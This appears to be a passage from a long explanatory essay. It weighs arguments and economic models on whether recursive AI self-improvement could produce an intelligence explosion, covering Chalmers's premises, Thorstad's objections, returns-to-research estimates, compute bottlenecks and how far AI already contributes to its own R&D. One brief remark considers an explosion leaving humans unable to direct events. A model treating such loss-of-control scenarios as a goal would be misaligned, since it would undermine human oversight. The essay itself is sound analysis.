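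His own forecasts went wrong in the same way. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. The Intel chip he was expecting that year was to have roughly 3 billion transistors, and the 2022 figure is more than thirty times that. He also announced the end of the "Internet rush" and expected the share of people online to settle for about a decade at 72 percent in the United States and 33 percent outside the US and the European Union. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world was online. Forecasters can go wrong by predicting a levelling-off too early as well as by extending an exponential too far.

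### A chart that always points to now

Modis is more persuasive about the milestones, since he knew where the data came from. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. People also remember recent events better than distant ones. When someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. He concedes that this bias alone could produce the whole accelerating pattern. If so, adding more lists would not help, because all their compilers lived at about the same time.

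The writer Kevin Kelly found a problem with the chart itself in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he reposted after twenty years because he still believed it. On the chart, the gap after each event is roughly proportional to how long ago the event happened, so the gaps must shrink to zero at the date from which the author counts back, which is roughly when he drew the chart. Kelly argues that someone drawing it in 1800 would have found a singularity due in 1800. Modis's data support this. Of the 28 milestones he distilled from the lists, 21 are at least 4,900 years old. Counting from 1800 instead of 2000 changes their ages by about 4 percent at most, too little to see on a scale that runs to billions of years.

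Kelly also points out that an exponential curve on ordinary graph paper seems to shoot upward near the right-hand edge of the graph, wherever that edge is. This objection doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, which goes to infinity at a fixed date regardless of where the graph ends.

Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agrees that nobody should extend the milestone line into the future. He locates the singularity by the level a trend reaches rather than by the shape of the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The curve looked identical when the Internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, but this time the world changed. This is a good answer, but it means the chart can't be evidence for a date. The date has to come from an estimate of how much computing power would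 match human intelligence, and from the assumption that people will have the right software by then.

Modis extended the trend line as a test. If change kept growing exponentially from one milestone to the next, each gap would be about half the previous one, and the next milestones would fall in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020. By 2022 there would be a milestone every six days, and change would become infinite within a year. An S-curve fits the same data slightly better and puts the next milestone in 2033. Change did not become infinite, but if large language models count as a milestone, the S-curve's prediction was about a decade too late.

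Economic statistics are harder for Kurzweil to explain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that the great improvements in American life came between 1870 and 1970, from one-time changes such as the arrival of electric light, running water and the car. He argued that productivity has mostly grown more slowly since. If overall progress had doubled in pace every decade, growth should have risen enormously over that time. Kurzweil replies that the statistics miss improvements in quality, such as the difference between a computer from 1985 and one that costs the same today. They do miss some of these improvements, but they would have to miss nearly all of them for his law to hold across the whole economy.

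So the law seems to describe computing fairly well but technology in general rather badly. Its general form is also hard to test. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complains that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable. For example, he predicted that computers would disappear by 2010, and smartphones fulfill that prediction only on a generous reading.

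### Chalmers's argument from design

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that critics would have to decide which one to deny. He does not rely on hardware trends because he thinks software has been a bigger obstacle to AI. In his terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

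1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the argument would be trivially true if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. A treaty against building AI+ would be a defeater, but if minds above the human level turned out to be impossible, a premise would be false.

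Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Philosophers have objected to both arguments. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that no computer program can match a human mind, and John Searle argued that a perfect simulation might understand nothing. Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that an AI need not be a conventional computer, and to Searle that he is measuring intelligence by behaviour. A machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

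Critics once attacked this premise more than any other. In 2010 Chalmers himself would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years. He thought machine learning or artificial evolution might well produce it, but doubted that direct programming would, even with a large database of knowledge about the world. By 2024 Thorstad, one of the most thorough critics of the singularity, was willing to grant the premise for the sake of argument.

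The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always have room for improvement.

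A critic could deny this premise by saying that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level, but either would be a strange coincidence. Kelly suggests a less strange version. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but cannot build a mind smarter than its own, and people only assume that they can build one smarter than theirs. This objection is weaker than it sounds because no single person has to build such a mind. Thousands of researchers with computers can build things that none of them could design alone.

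### The proportionality thesis

For the third premise, Chalmers restates Good's feedback loop as a mathematical induction. If each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least a fixed proportion, enough generations will lead to superintelligence.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence, if such a number means anything. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th reaches that level. But the gains might shrink, and Chalmers himself gives the example of a 10 percent gain followed by 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. In that case the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than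 they were at the start. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) and adds that most AI research has shown diminishing returns of this kind.

Walsh considers his strongest objection to be that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. A brilliant chess player, for example, may have no idea how to make anyone better at chess. These abilities do differ, but Chalmers did not overlook this. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) notes in reply that Chalmers's proof explicitly assumes a link between them, called the proportionality thesis.

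Proportionality doesn't determine how long each generation takes. A hundred generations could take a year or a thousand years. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds that the new machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. That makes them think faster, but it won't shorten the wait for a factory or an experiment.

His evidence for the thesis itself is thin, consisting mainly of the observation that small differences in design ability can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and doesn't show that small differences in ability would keep having such large effects. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have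 designed a computer. If so, the example shows that design ability matters, but not whether general intelligence produces it.

Chalmers has a partial defence against the first point. He needs the thesis to hold only for one type of machine that people can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. This is a much weaker assumption than that it holds for all possible minds, but he still needs evidence for those steps.

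### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even steady exponential growth may be too slow, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models much faster growth, in which intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence.

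Thorstad then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find once the easier ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Machines would be better researchers than people in some ways, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, so it will affect any researcher. His examples do not show whether this difficulty grows faster than the number and skill of machine researchers, which would have to be measured.

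Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If nine hours of a ten-hour job become instantaneous and the tenth stays the same, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster. Engineers can often redesign a process to avoid its slowest step, though, for example by testing an idea on a small model before training a large one. Even a tenfold speedup in AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year. Limits on energy and materials will also stop growth at some point, though not necessarily near the human level.

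Thorstad's most distinctive objection is that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. He invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to supply a measure on which performance grows exponentially.

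Exponential trends are not hard to find, because whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo rating system used for chess, a player who is 400 points stronger should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player who is 800 points stronger about a hundred. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Likewise, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

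This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it is also a problem for his opponents. Chalmers admits that for any scale on which his argument works, there is another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He can only appeal to a scale that matches intuition, and few people have an intuition about what "twice as intelligent" means. It seems better to ask how quickly machines would make discoveries, because people can count and date them.

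Thorstad also examines Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of making further progress). An explosion needs high effort and low difficulty for a sustained period. Bostrom suggested, for example, that an AI could improve quickly by training on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible, but sees no reason why they would continue for long. Since 2014, models have improved greatly by training on much of the public Internet, but developers can't repeat that gain, which fits his reading of this example.

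Thorstad's objections are strongest against the full hypothesis, in which machines become thousands of times more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That smaller advance may matter more to people worried about losing control, because an intelligence explosion that stopped at ten times human ability would not meet his definition but might still leave humans unable to direct events.

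Some sceptics argue more simply that nobody has seen an explosion begin. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reported that no system had yet shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help, and that models' errors in predicting text had so far fallen along the expected curve, with no acceleration. It also quoted a review which found that people still controlled the important choices at every stage of training. The smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks, because the argument for one is about what happens once machines make those choices.

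### Whether intelligence is the right quantity

Thorstad assumes, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and can be meaningfully compared across machines, but other critics do not. A person can be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging character, and a machine's abilities may be even more uneven. One critic, writing for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting his argument. The published paper does define them, but in terms of intelligence, so part of the complaint still applies.

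Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs an ability that meets three conditions: systems with more of it can create systems with more still, people can build machines that have more of it than they do, and increases in it bring increases in other abilities that people care about. Programming could plausibly meet the first condition. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that had become better at coding were also better at producing coding agents, at least for a while.

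This version of the argument is better, and its conclusion is narrower. An explosion, even if one happened, would not necessarily produce a machine that was superhuman at everything. An explosion in programming ability could improve scientific reasoning too, while wisdom or political skill lagged far behind. Chalmers accepts that whether one ability improves with another is an open question in each case.

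François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain needs a human body, a childhood among other people, and a culture that supplies language, books and tools. Chollet argued that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom make exceptional discoveries because their circumstances limit what they can do. On his view, no individual mind designs one greater than itself. That takes the combined work of a civilization, to which a single brilliant machine would be one more contributor.

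Yudkowsky replied the same year that surroundings can't explain everything. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or do physics, so the brain makes an enormous difference to what a mind can get from its environment. A new AI would also start with the Internet, laboratories and a large stock of human knowledge. Chollet's point counts against Good's picture of a lone machine that leaves humanity behind, but much less against the research loop, in which thousands of copies of a model work with people, tools and one another. If civilization is what improves itself, adding millions of capable researchers to it should speed up that improvement.

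The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker raised a related doubt in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). A faster mind does not automatically know more, because people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world. Prediction also depends on observing the world. In a chaotic system such as the weather, measurements ten times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only a few days, and even the cleverest forecaster cannot make up for measurements that nobody took. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a similar argument against Bostrom, that better algorithms alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion. A machine that reasons better will still need more data and hardware, and progress will slow if these become harder to get as it improves.

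The objection rules out an AI that deduces the laws of nature in an afternoon. But it assumes that existing programs learn nearly everything they can from their data, which they don't. A child learns to speak from perhaps tens of millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions. A better algorithm might close much of that gap without any new measurements. A more intelligent researcher can also choose more informative experiments, and many experiments in AI research need only a computer. *Don't Fear the Reaper* concedes that its argument is not decisive. Pinker's point is stronger in fields such as medicine, where trials last for years however quickly researchers think.

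### What AI researchers have thought

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. In one question, they asked how likely a version of the explosion argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, progress would speed up, including in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

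| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the researchers thought the argument was probably wrong, but only about a quarter confidently dismissed it. When AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, repeated the question in 2022, 54 percent chose "about even" or higher, compared with 50 percent in 2016. A much larger survey in 2023 found a similar split. These researchers were experts on building AI, not necessarily on economic growth, and most of those invited did not reply. They also answered before AI systems did much AI research.

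Much of the disagreement may be about speed. The 2022 survey also asked what would happen in the thirty years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave an 80 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten.

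## Would each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

When a machine does the improving, each improvement changes both sides of Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. A better machine supplies more effort but faces harder problems. If one round of improvement doubles the effort, progress speeds up by a third when the next step is one and a half times as hard, and slows by a third when it is three times as hard.

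The ratio is hard to dispute, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone finds out how fast the difficulty rises. Economists have a version they can fit to data.

### A model with one unknown

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. In a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the percentage growth rate of *S* is proportional to research effort times *S^(−b)*. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the percentage by which the same team can improve it each year.

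Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S* times *S^(−b)*, or *S^(1−b)*. It rises as the software improves if *b* is below 1, and falls if *b* is above 1. (Sandberg's exponent *φ* is 2 − *b* here, so *φ* above 1 and *b* below 1 are the same condition.)

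Economists usually quote 1/*b*, the returns to research, which is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With *b* = 0.5 the returns are 2, and doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as good. With *b* = 2 the returns are 0.5, and the same doubling makes it only 41 percent better. Growth accelerates only if the returns exceed 1, because each doubling of research then improves the software more than enough to double the AI workforce again. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes something similar, but returns to research can at least be measured.

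If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take the following times.

| Doubling | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All later doublings | 7.2 in total | 12 each | twice as long each time |

With *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings takes about 41 months in total. With *b* = 2, the fifth doubling alone takes sixteen years.

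A fuller version of the model accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, the returns fall by about 30 percent. That would lower returns of 1.25 to 0.88, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating explosively. AI researchers might duplicate work more than people do, since thousands of copies of one model may all have the same idea.

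### Chips, molecules and diminishing returns

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research had become less productive in field after field. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Figures like this one and Thorstad's on new drugs look like strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

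But a factor of 18 is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same period. Returns to research on chips were therefore about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if better chips had done the research themselves.

The economists' model also offers a reply to an argument that the novelist Ramez Naam made in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* in 2014. Intel, he wrote, used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. The model predicts this, because faster chips helped Intel's engineers but could not replace them, so research effort grew only as fast as the industry hired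 people and bought equipment.

Naam also made a mathematical argument. Many problems become much harder as they get bigger, and even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need four times the computing for a system twice the size. If designing intelligence is like that, he calculated, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one 19 percent more intelligent than itself, and no later machine would ever be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

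These numbers follow if every machine has the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch, but real researchers build on earlier work. With that correction, Naam's square law becomes the case *b* = 2, in which improvement never stops but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. His conclusion that there is no explosion still holds, but it depends entirely on the exponent, which he took from chemistry by analogy.

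### The time around the loop

Reaching infinity at 41 months requires doublings that take a day, then a second, and eventually arbitrarily little time. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. With *b* = 0.5, the first eight doublings take 38 months and make the software 256 times as good. After that it doubles once a month, so it never becomes infinite. At the end of the fourth year it is about 200,000 times as good as at the start.

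In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proved a more general result. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI began helping with research at once. In practice, an improvement cannot help with the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If a system's ability starts at 1 and grows by its own square on each trip around the loop, it goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the system's ability is still finite after any number of trips. The continuous equation for the same process reaches infinity in the time the loop takes to get from 1 to 2.

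To reach infinity by some date, a system therefore has to go around the loop infinitely many times before then, so the generation time has to fall toward zero fast enough for all those trips to fit. The only other condition in Ord's theorem is that the improvements add up without limit. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the trips fit into about a century, and even steadily shrinking improvements can produce a singularity.

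This result separates two kinds of growth that Jones's equation combines. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no such date. In continuous models, this happens only under narrow conditions, for example if each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. When each cycle of improvement takes time, it becomes the normal case. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

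A minimum generation time is a weaker restriction than a minimum doubling time. A company that needs at least a month to train each new model might still get a bigger improvement from each one than from the one before, so the doubling time could keep falling.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A generation takes decades when the improvement is a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips, months when it is a better way of training models, and seconds when it is a change to the code around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes, and the hyperagents' progress did level off.

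Ord considers it quite plausible that progress will be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and then accelerate as AI shortens the loop. When the loop can get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, much faster than before, and then level off as the software approaches some ceiling. This curve is less dramatic than a hyperbola, but Ord warns that even a constant speed-up of AI research could be dangerously fast.

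### Are the returns above 1?

Researchers estimate returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure efficiency growth by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. If software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the returns are 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applied this method to several kinds of software and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, used data on computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for vision and language models in 2025.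 Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the newest estimate and compares all these estimates.

| Source | Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several kinds | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
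| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The measurements are too rough to give a firmer answer. Published estimates of how fast the algorithms behind leading language models have improved range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, the low estimate would mean returns of 0.8 and the high one returns of 2.1. Research effort is also becoming harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but a head count leaves out the research that AI now does.

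The method also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. Tadepalli points out that in Jones's model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

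Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for roughly half of that growth. Because long tasks are rarer than short ones, each doubling automates an estimated 60 percent of the work that people still had to do. These figures put the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are lower, at 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

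Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from its range. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect the published evidence, much of it weak. In the simulations, knowing how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other quantities together. At the model's central estimate, lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion.

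### The strength of the loop today

Those estimates concern a loop that AI can eventually run largely by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiplied three numbers and checked whether the product exceeded 1.

1. The returns to research, which they put at about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
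2. The response of AI capability to better algorithms. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put this number at about 6.5.
3. The increase in research effort from one more point on that index. Nobody has measured this directly.

The product exceeds 1 only if the third number is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 increased its research effort by more than about 15 percent.

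To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. They assume the gain was close to nothing in February 2025, 16 index points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They think even this is very likely too high, partly because engineers' labour is only one input to research.

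By this estimate the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so it could not sustain an acceleration on its own. But as long as companies keep adding people and computing power, a loop of constant strength 0.56 would eventually multiply the resulting growth by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. The strength is probably not constant, though. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over more than a year would hide a recent increase.

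In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list many ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. They write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

Fast progress would not settle the question either. More money and chips can speed up growth while the self-improvement loop remains weak. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration at first. Ord points out that returns above 1 today might not stay there.

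### Can more researchers replace more computing power?

AI research needs researchers to think of experiments and computers to run them. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for computers. Whether they would depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can always make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, fixed computing power limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

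A simple case shows how much depends on this number. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and only the number of researchers grows. Total research effort then increases as follows.

| Researchers | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as many | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
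| 1,000 times as many | 266 times | 32 times | 2.00 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. Companies should respond by shifting heavily toward computing if it can easily replace researchers, but not if they need both in fixed proportions. The four companies did shift heavily, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58.

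Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of the leading models. If researchers need experiments at close to full scale, progress depends on how many of these a company can run. Full-scale experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

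Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

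The disagreement is about how researchers learn from experiments. Those who expect an explosion say that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and waste fewer. Forethought adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can do more and more. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at full scale. Better algorithms also make the leading models more capable, so an experiment at last year's frontier is no longer at the frontier.

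Much depends on whether AI becomes better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a researcher can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage in this skill doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. A growing advantage could, because each generation of AI would make compute less of a bottleneck for the next.

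Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give the sceptics some further support. They found that improvements in algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, better ones would bring little benefit without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Companies were building ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find them.

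If the elasticity is below 1 and computing power is fixed, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. But computing power has been growing, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year. This allows a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns companies more revenue, which they can spend on chips to produce still better AI. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, though probably more slowly, because factories and power stations take time to build.

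### Where improvement would stop

Some parts of AI software have an obvious ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, research can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. AI might rapidly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, then progress would slow until AI could help with the other parts.

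At the other extreme, physics sets limits on computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a data centre drawing a gigawatt can erase at most about 3 × 10^29 bits a second, however good its chips are. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses such limits, along with limits on memory and communication, to work out when growth to infinity in finite time is impossible.

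The practical ceiling is probably somewhere in between. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and whatever AI can learn from the available data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also predicts that hyperbolic growth will bend into an S-curve long before the date when it would reach infinity. The height of the ceiling matters more than the shape of the curve, and nobody knows how high it is.

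Some measures of ability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, though its accuracy would only have risen to 100 percent. Ord warns that METR's time horizons are somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work that METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

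Davidson and Houlden combined these considerations in a simulation of what would follow if AI fully automated AI research. The simulation includes the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the waste from many researchers working in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. They guess there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 percent.

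## How much do AI systems already contribute to building their successors?

Davidson and Houlden's guesses start from the point when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which leaves people in charge of most of it.

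Nobody can work out a rate of progress from a share like this. Commenting on an Anthropic chart of how far Claude has automated the company's research, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating them need not speed up progress. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies ship products somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

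### Code counts and staff surveys

The easiest measures to count are not very informative. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Staff estimates are even higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, so the figure is weak evidence.

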